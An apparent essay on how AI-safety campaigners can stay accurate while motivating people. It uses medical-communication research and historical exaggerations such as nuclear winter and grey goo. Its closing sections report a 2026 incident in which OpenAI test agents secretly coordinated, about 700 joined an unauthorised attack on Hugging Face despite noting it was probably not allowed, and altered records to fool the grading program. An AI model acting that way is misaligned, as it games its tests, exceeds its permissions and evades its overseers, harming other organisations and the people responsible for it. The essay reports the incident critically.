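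She tells a meeting, "Together we can keep AI safe." A man in the audience accepts her earlier figure of 20 per cent for the risk. He guesses from her confident tone that the campaign has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and he takes "safe" to mean that winning would remove the whole risk. He therefore expects the campaign to reduce the risk by 0.60 × 20, or 12 percentage points, which is 24 times her own estimate.

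| | Speaker | Listener |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the campaign wins | 10% | 60% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it wins | 15% | 0% |
| Expected fall in risk | 0.5 points | 12 points |
| Average risk that remains | 19.5% | 8% |

The listener has made two moderate errors. He overestimates the chance of winning by a factor of six and the value of winning by a factor of four, so he overestimates the campaign's expected value by a factor of 24. He also goes home thinking the campaign has cut the danger by more than half, when the speaker thinks the danger has hardly changed.

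The speaker could protest that she said "can", which is true of anything possible, but listeners can still draw a false conclusion from a true statement, a problem familiar to cancer doctors. *Patients and family caregivers report high treatment expectations during palliative chemotherapy* points out that a doctor may truthfully say a tumour is responding to treatment, and the patient may think she is being cured. In *Expectations and perception of cancer treatment goals in previously untreated patients*, more than 80 per cent of patients whose chemotherapy could only relieve or delay their disease believed it might cure them. Most patients were still satisfied with their doctors' communication, so an audience's approval is poor evidence that it has understood the message.

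The listener's 60 per cent is made up, and a real audience might be much more sceptical. A campaigner can find out by asking people after a talk how likely they think the campaign is to win and how much danger would remain if it did. If their answers are far from her own estimates, she should change the sentence, even if each word of it is defensible.

Her own figures may also be too optimistic, because she assumes that the campaign can only help. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that it backfires, for instance by discrediting the cause, and raises the risk from 20 to 25 per cent. That reduces the campaign's expected benefit by 0.05 × 5, or 0.25 percentage points, which halves it.

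### A sentence that is hopeful and accurate

The speaker could instead say, "I think there's a one in five chance that AI ends in catastrophe. We'll probably lose this campaign, but we have about a one in ten chance of winning, and that would cut the danger by a quarter. With everyone's life at stake, I think that's worth fighting for."

This gives people a reason to act without inflating their chances. If catastrophe means that all eight billion people die, lowering its probability by half a percentage point saves 40 million lives on average. That average can mislead, though, because the campaign would have only a one in 200 chance of making the difference between catastrophe and survival. Some people will find that chance thrilling, while others will reasonably prefer to spend their evenings at a food bank, where they can see whom they have helped.

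A banner has room for only a few words, but it could read "Better odds are worth fighting for," which is harder to mistake for a promise than "Together we can keep AI safe." An organiser can also reserve her confidence for steps that she has good reason to think will work. If a dozen letters got her group a meeting with its MP last year, she can honestly tell new members that writing letters works for getting meetings.

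### The case for positive visions

Some people inside the movement complain that it warns the public about disaster but says too little about the good future that people could have. In the spring of 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries and found that a median of 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, while 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. That may be because people hear too little about AI's benefits, or they may have heard about both the benefits and the dangers and still be concerned.

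*Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay from mid-2025, compares the movement to someone trying to take a toxic marker from a toddler. If the adult just takes it away, the child gets upset, but she may happily accept a colourful whisk instead. The writer thinks people are likewise better at moving towards something they want than away from something they fear. The writer also recalls that shared hopes drew many people to the community around AI safety in 2011, and thinks nothing has replaced those hopes.

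There is some evidence that positive visions motivate people. In 2018 Julian Fernando and colleagues asked some participants to think about an ideal society. Those participants became more willing to criticise their own society and to try to change it, though the researchers measured their intentions rather than their actions. Comparing the ideal with their own society seemed to matter.

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has found that pleasant daydreams on their own can make people less likely to get what they want. In her 2002 study with Doris Mayer, German graduates who often fantasised about finding a good job sent out fewer applications and later earned less than other graduates, while those who expected to succeed did better. Oettingen recommends mental contrasting, in which a person imagines the outcome she wants and then the main obstacle to it. For example, an activist might picture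 a signed treaty and then the senator who is blocking it.

Mental contrasting makes people try harder only when they think they have a good chance, and it tends to make them give up when they think their chances are poor. This is sensible for someone choosing between careers, but it is awkward for a campaign with a 10 per cent chance of winning, whose leaders may be tempted to claim better odds. It would be more honest for the organiser with the letters to have her members do the exercise on getting their next meeting with their MP, which they probably can, instead of on the survival of humanity.

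It also matters what a positive vision leaves out. Woods imagines an AI that could end poverty, war and suffering, and says that working on AI safety means she no longer has to choose between causes. One reader found it suspicious that a single cause would serve every other, and thought the hope of building a being better than humans sounded religious. Another defended the essay as an attempt to motivate people, not to show that AI safety should come first. That defence works for someone who has already examined the arguments and needs motivation, but not for a newcomer at a recruitment stall, who would naturally take the promise of utopia as a reason to join.

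AI companies also promise cures and abundance, and cite them as a reason to move quickly. A campaigner who describes those benefits and asks for a pause should admit that a pause would delay them. Felix De Simone avoids this problem by speaking about campfires and mothers hugging their children, which people already have and would not lose in a pause.

### When despair is the less accurate message

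Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and tells people that they are doomed overstates the danger by a factor of five. That message can be comforting, though people rarely call it that, because those who are certain to lose have no reason to act. Even campaigners with very high estimates usually leave room for success. MIRI, for example, described the world's situation as "extremely dire" when it explained its strategy in 2024, and has since campaigned for an international halt.

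Despair can also rest on a poor comparison. People sometimes compare humanity facing superintelligence to Native Americans facing European settlers. The comparison shows how badly an encounter with a stronger power can go, but Native Americans could not have stopped the settlers from sailing. The people building superintelligence live under governments that could stop them, and many of those people say they are worried too.

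Defeatism can be self-fulfilling. If everyone who might join a campaign stays at home because they expect it to fail, it will fail, and they will think they were right. People may also underestimate how many others agree with them. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues reported in 2022 that between 66 and 80 per cent of Americans supported major climate policies, while the average American thought only 37 to 43 per cent did. Correcting a mistake like that can give people hope while making their beliefs more accurate.

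Optimists can misuse the same reasoning. If confidence brings people in, a leader may announce that victory is likely to make it so. She can avoid this by saying what her forecast depends on: "If a hundred of us turn up, I think we have a real chance of getting this council to act. If ten of us do, I doubt it." Both forecasts can be accurate, and the listener can see how his own decision would affect the chance of success. The organisers of the Washington march did something similar when they made the march conditional on pledges.

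### Comfort for people who are already frightened

Members of the movement need comfort, just as recruits do. *Feelings about the end of the world* describes how its writer read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, and cried at the thought that their son might not reach adulthood. The writer had already been hit hard by the news that a friend's spouse had a condition with even a 1 per cent chance of death.

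*Consider chilling out in 2028* argues that such fear has become a problem in itself. People in a burning house need to be alarmed, its writer says, but people whose house is sinking into quicksand over decades would exhaust themselves by staying alarmed and be in just as much danger. The writer blames two decades of frightening people into action for burnout, manipulative tactics and deceit about what some projects were for. The writer also suggests that much of the desperation comes from early emotional pain, so that talk of doom is partly a plea to be held. It recommends that the community seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels "basically like it does today".

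In the first reply to *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a reader agreed that people should keep some faith in humanity and be able to picture a good future, but objected to the date. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, and even the *AI 2027* team thought 2029 more likely than 2027. A quiet 2028 would therefore be consistent with about 80 per cent of the forecasts people had registered, so it would give them little reason to relax. The essay's condition for relaxing also looks less likely to be met since AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

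The theory about emotional pain has a different weakness. It might explain why someone is terrified, but that person could still be right about the danger. The writer accepts that the danger is real and that the theory would be hard to disprove, and only asks people to consider it. A member who took the theory as an answer to the arguments about AI would be comforted into giving up a belief that nobody had refuted.

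In April 2022, Yudkowsky proposed that members of the movement aim to "die with dignity". *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains his reasoning. People who think nothing they do is likely to save humanity often do nothing. They could try to change their psychology, which is hard. They could make themselves believe that success is likely, but beliefs are connected, so one false belief will produce others. An activist who convinces herself that a bill is bound to pass may spend the whole year's budget on it. Yudkowsky preferred to change the goal from survival to improving the odds of survival. He measured progress on a logarithmic scale, where doubling the odds counts the same whether they start at 1 to 1,000 or at 1 to 2. People can then make progress even if they will probably fail to save humanity.

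The goal is accurate, but its name is not very helpful. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* points out that "die with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill people who end their lives. Its writer had just met a leading researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. The alternative, "play to your outs", comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player looks for her "outs", the few cards that could still win her the game, and plays as if she might draw one, staying hopeful even though she knows she will probably lose.

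Readers replied that, unlike a card player, who knows what is in her deck, nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. One worried that people would base their plans on one convenient but unlikely assumption, then another, until they were living in a fantasy. A plan that needs three independent lucky events, each with a 30 per cent chance, has less than a 3 per cent chance of working. The same reader suspected that people liked the new phrase mainly because it was less depressing than the old one.

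Some advice makes no forecasts, so people can follow it without believing that the danger is small. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* repeats a list its writer made in 2022, which tells people to be gentle with themselves, think for themselves, avoid rash acts and be patient about helping. The writer later judged this fine advice but not a full answer to the weight of expecting to lose everyone.

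### Support in facing the facts

*Consider chilling out in 2028* describes an example of such support at a retreat in about 2015. The writer was explaining how humanity ignored its real problems. The facilitator said he didn't understand all of it, but that the writer seemed upset, and offered a hug. The writer cried and felt cared for. The facilitator did not misstate the danger, because he gave no opinion on it.

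His hug offered support in facing the facts. A speaker who tells frightened people that the experts have the danger under control is reassuring them about the facts themselves, which is honest only if she believes it and has good reason to. Cancer care is a good test of whether these two kinds of comfort can be separated, because doctors have to tell frightened people bad news and then look after them. Van Vliet and Epstein (2014), in *Current State of the Art and Science of Patient-Clinician Communication*, write that patients have a need to know and a need to feel known.

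False comfort can win people's trust at first. In *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015) showed 100 cancer patients two videos of actors playing doctors. Both doctors made the same number of sympathetic remarks, but one gave a more optimistic message. Patients thought the more optimistic doctor was more compassionate, and 57 preferred him. He was also considered trustworthy by 63 patients, compared with 39 for the other doctor. A clinician who had thought honesty was the most respectful thing to offer a patient wrote in *Communication of Bad News to Patients* that the result "gave me pause".

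That advantage may not last. *The Effect of Message Content and Clinical Outcome on Patients' Perception* (Tanco, Azhar and colleagues, 2017) reports a second trial, in which patients later read that the illness had got worse. They still found the optimistic doctor compassionate, but fewer would now choose him for themselves or their families. A campaigner who promises too much might likewise keep people's affection but lose their trust in her forecasts.

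Van Vliet, van der Wall and colleagues (2013) tested hard facts and warm support together in *Explicit prognostic information and reassurance about nonabandonment*, which neither of the other trials did. The 104 women in the study, about half of whom had current or past breast cancer, watched scripted consultations in which an oncologist either gave survival figures or stayed vague, and either did or did not promise to stand by the patient. The figures reduced the women's uncertainty without making them more anxious, and the promise reduced both uncertainty and anxiety. The women were most satisfied, and felt most able to cope, when the doctor gave the figures and made the promise.

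Research on real patients supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Van der Velden and colleagues reviewed a study of 590 people with advanced cancer. Patients whose doctors had told them their life expectancy were much less likely to overestimate it by years. They were no sadder or more anxious than the others, and got on with their doctors just as well. But doctors may have chosen to tell patients who seemed able to bear it. A smaller study in the review found that patients who had asked for their prognosis and received it were more distressed than patients who had asked not to hear it.

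The review also describes a method campaigners could copy. Kiely and colleagues asked 505 people with a current or past diagnosis of cancer to compare a single average survival time with a set of three scenarios: best, typical and worst. Sixty-eight per cent thought the three scenarios conveyed hope, against 44 per cent for the average, and fewer found the scenarios upsetting than found the average upsetting. An organiser could describe one future in which governments act in time, one in which they cope without a clear plan and one in which everyone dies, and say how likely she thinks each is. She should sound less sure than a doctor, who can draw on the records of thousands of earlier patients.

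People differ in how much information about a threat they can handle. In van Vliet's experiment, women who habitually looked for such information reacted less well to the figures than other women. Such people may be common in a movement of worried readers, though nobody seems to have checked. An organiser can ask a new member how much she wants to hear, as a doctor might, and answer her questions truthfully.

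Support can also change people's factual beliefs. Meijers, Stouthard and colleagues (2022), in *Possible alleviation of symptoms and side effects*, showed 160 women a consultation about chemotherapy. In some versions the oncologist added that the patient was "not alone" and that the team would take the best possible care of her. These assurances increased trust and satisfaction but, unlike in van Vliet's experiment, did not reduce anxiety. They also led the women to expect side effects such as nausea and hair loss to be milder and less likely, although the oncologist had said nothing new about how often they occur.

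That mistake may help a patient, because people who expect milder side effects sometimes have them. But AI will not become safer because a volunteer feels looked after. An organiser who has told a frightened newcomer that she is not alone and can ring at any hour should therefore repeat the one-in-five estimate before they part.

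## What exaggeration costs a campaign

Exaggeration loses campaigners their audience less reliably than its critics suggest when they warn, as they often do, that the public will find out and stop listening. Some speakers who overstate their case keep their audience, while the climate scientist Stephen Schneider spent years answering for an exaggeration he had never recommended.

### Schneider's double bind

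In October 1989 the magazine *Discover* printed an interview in which Schneider described a "double ethical bind". As a scientist he had to tell the whole truth, including every doubt, but as a human being he also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which required public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have." He said that each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

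Opponents usually left that sentence out. A Detroit newspaper attacked Schneider over the remark in an editorial, according to ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009). In 1996 the economist Julian Simon quoted him in the newsletter of the American Physical Society as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had said nothing of the kind. Simon told the editor about the mistake after the issue was printed, but Schneider replied that even Simon's corrected version was out of context.

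Schneider said he had been criticising the media's demand for soundbites. The full quotation supports him, though less clearly than his defenders think, because "we have to" can mean either that scientists feel pressure or that they should give in to it. Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) printed the whole passage to show how critics had cut it, but the first commenter saw no real difference between the two versions.

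The remark did not end Schneider's influence. Santer and Ehrlich, two admiring colleagues, write in their memoir *Stephen Henry Schneider* (2024) that he advised eight American administrations, some of them before the interview. The National Academy of Sciences elected him in 2002.

He proposed two ways out of the bind. Scientists could look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. They could also write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the caveats. This second remedy protects a speaker's honesty better than it protects her audience, since most people who hear a slogan will never read the book. He also wanted scientists to say which of their probabilities rested on data and which on judgement. That rule would suit anyone who quotes odds on extinction.

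### Nuclear winter

Schneider had already helped correct an alarming forecast. In December 1983 the journal *Science* published a study by the astronomer Carl Sagan and four other scientists of what a nuclear war would do to the climate. Their simple model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or the warmth of the oceans. In many of their simulated wars, smoke and dust cut sunlight to a few per cent of normal, and temperatures on land fell to between −15 and −25 °C. In a companion paper, a group of biologists wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

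Sagan had announced the results nearly eight weeks earlier in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across America. He also argued that governments should cut their arsenals below the size that could set off such a winter.

In 1986 Schneider and Starley Thompson reported much milder cooling, more like autumn than winter, in a three-dimensional model that included winds and the oceans' heat. They judged the chance of a global apocalypse "vanishingly low", although they still expected serious harm to crops. By 1990 Sagan's group had also lowered its estimates.

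Sagan lost more credibility over a related forecast. In early 1991, when Iraqi forces were setting fire to Kuwait's oil wells, he warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. The smoke darkened the sky over the Gulf, but too little of it rose that high to disrupt farming in South Asia. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes.

The exaggeration did not clearly harm policy. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act against nuclear weapons, but politicians' memories of their own motives are not strong evidence, and he had many other reasons to disarm. The Pentagon accepted in 1985 that a nuclear winter was possible, and presented it as another argument for its existing policies, including missile defence.

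The exaggeration also hurt other scientists. In a 2003 lecture, the novelist Michael Crichton cited nuclear winter as an example of politics corrupting science, then used it to cast doubt on global warming. The theory has since regained support. From 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues ran modern climate models and again found freezing summers in major farming regions after a full-scale war between America and Russia, though other researchers think Robock's group assumes too much smoke. Sagan's group may therefore have been right about the danger but too confident in a crude model. People who remember only that scientists exaggerated nuclear winter probably now underestimate the danger.

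### Grey goo

The engineer Eric Drexler regretted the image of "gray goo" more than the calculation behind it. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described molecule-sized machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, and within two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, though Drexler added that they would run out of raw materials long before that. He also warned that tougher machines, able to get what they needed from nature, might spread too fast for anyone to stop. He called this the "gray goo problem".

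The name spread much further than the conditions Drexler had attached to it. Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, discussed grey goo in a widely read essay in 2000, and Crichton published a thriller about a swarm of tiny machines in 2002. When the then Prince Charles raised concerns about nanotechnology, headline writers said he feared grey goo. He later wrote that he had never used the term and did not believe in the scenario.

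In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a correction. They wrote that molecular factories would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild, so nobody was likely to release grey goo by accident, and building it on purpose would be very difficult. They worried more that people would use such factories to make weapons in huge quantities. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

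In 2003 Congress authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for nanotechnology research, but hardly any went to the molecular factories Drexler wanted. He thought other scientists had kept their distance partly because of the goo. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley told him in print, "You and people around you have scared our children." But Smalley also thought the machines were chemically impossible, so Drexler might have struggled to get funding even if he had called the goo something plainer.

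Both cases show that people can keep repeating a memorable phrase after its author tries to correct it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries the same risk. Neither case proves, however, that exaggeration ruins a cause.

### When a confident speaker is wrong

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and three colleagues tested how people judge confident and hesitant witnesses after learning that they made a mistake. In one of the two experiments, which *The Psychologist* describes, two witnesses testified about a car accident, and people at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the hesitant one more credible. The minor error had made the confident witness's testimony about the accident less believable.

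In three studies published in 2013, other researchers found no such penalty. People who had acted confident kept their standing in a group even after the other members saw clear evidence that these people were worse at the task than they had seemed.

Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) tried to explain the difference in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*. They asked people to choose between two possible partners or advisers, one confident and one cautious. Some confident candidates stated their certainty in words, while others showed it only through their voice and posture. Participants at first preferred the confident candidates, however they expressed their confidence. After learning that the candidates had performed poorly, participants judged those who had stated their confidence less favorably than the cautious ones, but still favored those who had only shown it. However, they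 also penalized a confident manner when it was clearly tied to a claim that others could check.

The likely reason is that someone who has only sounded sure can deny having promised anything. This gives campaigners a bad incentive to sound sure without being specific. A speaker who gives a date and a probability tells her audience much more than one who talks gravely about "what is coming", but she takes a bigger risk with her reputation. Since nobody can yet check claims about superintelligence, listeners may never get the chance to punish an overstatement.

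These experiments last minutes and involve strangers with no enemies. A real campaigner has loyal supporters who may forgive an exaggeration and opponents who keep a record of what she has said. How much an exaggeration hurts her probably depends less on the average listener than on whether someone has a reason to look for the error.

### Caveats that earn trust and caveats that lose it

Listeners don't always punish doubt, so campaigners don't always have to choose between trust and calibration. For *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Lauren Howe and four colleagues showed a representative sample of Americans predictions of how far global warming would raise the sea. Adding both a best and a worst case to the most likely figure increased people's trust in scientists and their acceptance of the message. Adding only the worst case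 did not. A campaigner who mentions only the most frightening possibility may therefore gain less than she expects.

The benefit disappeared when the scientists also admitted that nobody could measure the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, the researchers' account on Springer Nature Communities, warns against treating every kind of uncertainty alike.

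In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) compared numerical caveats with verbal ones in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read either that the figure could be between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000 or that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the four experiments, a numerical range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the figure (0.03), while the verbal caveat lowered it slightly (0.21).

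On immigration too, people's opinions affected how much they trusted a figure but not how they reacted to the caveat. Van der Bles and colleagues then tried the method with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. Those who read that unemployment was between 3.7 and 4.1 per cent trusted the statistic and the statisticians about as much as those who read only that it was 3.9 per cent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested Covid statistics on 10,519 people and again found that giving a range did not reduce trust in the source.

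A speaker can apply these results directly to anything that someone has measured. For example, "about 700 agents" is better than "a lot of agents, though nobody really knows". The results are harder to apply to forecasts of extinction. The unemployment figures described the present and came with narrow ranges that statisticians had calculated, whereas estimates of the risk from AI run from about 1 per cent to above 90 per cent and rest mostly on judgement. The most important caveat about superintelligence is that nobody knows how to put firm limits on the danger, which resembles the storm-surge caveat that cancelled the gain in Howe's experiment.

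A campaigner could protect people's trust by leaving that caveat out and giving a tidy range, but she would seem more reliable than she is, because no estimate is that precise. It would be more honest to say, "My guess is 20 per cent. Other people who study this say 1 per cent or 90, and nobody has a way to settle it yet," though she may lose some trust by saying so.

None of these experiments tested the plan to shock people first and add caveats later. They do suggest that its author was wrong to see caveats only as a burden, since some barely reduce a message's persuasiveness and a few increase it.

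### PauseAI US's press release

The movement has already had to correct itself in public. In early 2024, while Holly Elmore was planning a protest outside OpenAI for PauseAI US, the company removed a ban on military uses from its usage policy and began working with the Pentagon. Elmore decided that the protest should demand the ban's return. But her press release made the much more serious, and false, accusation that OpenAI had broken its charter, the document that sets out the company's founding commitments.

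She said she had confused two words while drafting, and the proofreaders missed the error because the sentence was grammatical. She then repeated it aloud, and later said she had "kind of convinced" herself that OpenAI had crossed the more serious line. Her experience fits Rob Miles's worry that advocates come to believe their own wording, although her error began as a slip, not a deliberate exaggeration.

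When she noticed the mistake, she spent hours tracing where she had made the claim and who might have repeated it. She corrected the text, added a note that an earlier version had said "charter", and told the protesters' group chat that the real offence was much less serious. She admitted that she could not reach people who had only seen a flyer. The protest went ahead with the same demand.

Mikhail Samin, who took part, thought this was not enough. He drafted a document that, as Elmore read it, accused her of deception and a bait and switch because she had not changed the theme more radically or cancelled. Elmore replied that she had made a stupid mistake and handled it honourably, and that PauseAI US would not submit to oversight by effective altruists.

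Elmore handled the correction well in most respects: she made it quickly, marked it in the text and told people the direction of the error. Keeping the protest was also defensible, because she had planned it before the news about the Pentagon, and the true complaint still stood. But anyone who came because of the charter had come for a false reason, and correcting the next printing of the flyers would not reach them. The known consequences were a quarrel with an ally and a miserable evening for Elmore. Nothing suggests that the public or OpenAI cared much, so the episode supports the case for accuracy more than the claim that outsiders punish mistakes.

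Elmore decided to have her first employee check every public statement. A second reader helps most by looking for accusations that have grown stronger since the first draft, as this one had.

### A forecast with a date on it

*AI 2027* gave dates and figures that readers could check, which was the opposite risk from the one taken by the vague speaker in Tenney's experiments. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed scenario gives people specific hypotheses to test, even if any one of them is unlikely.

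In February 2026 Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo marked their predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the speed they had predicted:

- They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, to reach 85 per cent by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5 per cent.
- They had expected the leading company to have annual revenue of about $18 billion. OpenAI had about $20 billion.
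- They had imagined rivals three to nine months behind the leader. They now thought the gap was two months at most.
- They had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research, partly because their estimate for early 2025 had been too high.

They judged most of their predictions about events to be on pace, but admitted that at least one had been easy. They also acknowledged an error in a graph they had shared. AI's ability to complete long coding tasks had advanced at 0.66 times the speed predicted by the faulty curve, and 1.04 times the speed predicted by a central curve from their original model.

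If progress continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, they wrote, the final leap to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the range became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Authors who grade their own work may grade it too generously. One reader pointed out that these authors had not named the company they thought was in the lead, which made their claim about the gap hard to check. But few campaigners publish anything that others could grade, and a group that lists its own errors leaves opponents less to expose.

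The title is harder to defend. When the scenario came out, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and during 2025 the authors moved their forecasts later. The title always implied more certainty about the year than the authors had, and careful grading of the forecasts cannot change it. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic imagines himself gloating at Christmas 2027 about how right he was. If superintelligence has not arrived by then, he will only need to quote the title. Nobody has tested whether a record of honest self-correction would protect the authors from that kind of attack.

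### One incident told three ways

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives campaigners a true story that is frightening enough without improvement. Both OpenAI and outside investigators have published reports on it. A flat version might read:

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They were apparently trying to cheat on the test.

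A vivid version can keep to the same facts:

OpenAI gave its AI agents a hacking test with some of their safeguards off, and meant each one to work alone. Some of the problems had no solution. Instead of giving up, about 1,200 agents found a way to talk to one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on another company, apparently to find out how the test would mark them. Some wrote that this was probably not allowed, and carried on. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents had carried out the attack.

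The exaggerated version is shorter:

"Thousands of AIs escaped from OpenAI, turned on their makers and attacked another company. They lied to cover their tracks. Nobody could stop them, and next time it will be a hospital."

The vivid version is moving without adjectives because it puts events in order and includes the detail about carrying on. But if a speaker cuts the words about safeguards to save time, her audience may think that the chatbots on their phones behave this way.

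Each sentence of the exaggerated version starts from something real, though the hospital is invented. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but only about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research. The agents tried to alter records of their actions, mostly to fool the program they expected to grade their work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked on the investigation, writes in his summary of it (2026) that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Hugging Face said it had caught and contained the attack before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

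Reassuring accounts were also wrong. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. The August reports show that some agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning as including the words "This is arguably unauthorized."

The motive is the hardest part to state accurately. According to early reports, the agents had broken in to steal answers. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI, publishing on the same day, still named attempts to look up solutions as a primary reason. Saying that the agents broke in "to cheat on a test" is accurate on either account. The cheating gained them nothing, because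 OpenAI's scoring program did not make the check they expected.

A careful speaker would also keep the word "apparently". Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at one week of activity, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says it withheld nothing else important to the conclusions without an explicit note. The written reasoning of the agents under study includes outbursts such as "OH MY GOD!" on discovering one another. Quoting that line would make a speech more vivid, but it would invite people to imagine a mind like their own, and the reports cannot show that the agents felt anything.

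### How far real incidents help

Before 2026, a campaigner who wanted a vivid story about AI escaping control usually had to make one up or describe a laboratory test. Now she can describe a real incident that the company it happened to has confirmed. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot", and the story alarmed many people in the Engagious focus groups. A speaker who argues that companies cannot reliably contain their most capable agents now faces little conflict between being vivid and being accurate.

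Campaigners still have to correct themselves as the facts change. Anyone who printed a leaflet in July saying that the agents stole answers repeated the best account then available, but would have needed to revise it in August. The companies revised their own accounts too. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such changes are a failure only when someone makes them silently, because a dated correction records what people knew and why it changed. A campaign can do the same by dating every account of an incident and leaving old errors visible beside their corrections.

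As with Adam Raine's death, an accurate account also has to say how common such cases are. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, so this one was not isolated. But few of an AI company's agents break into anything, and no one has published a rate. A speaker can say that dozens of cases are known and that nobody outside the companies knows the full number.

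Emotional appeal and accuracy still conflict most over extinction. The agents showed persistence, cooperation and a willingness to go beyond their instructions, all of which feature in arguments that superintelligence would be deadly. Their behaviour did not show that a more capable system would seek power for itself or kill anyone. A speaker who tells the story and then says "and that is why everyone will die" has skipped the part of the argument that people dispute. She could say instead, "These agents were apparently only trying to get a pass mark. I'm afraid of what much more capable ones might do to achieve a bigger goal. That's my own judgement, and the investigators didn't look into it."
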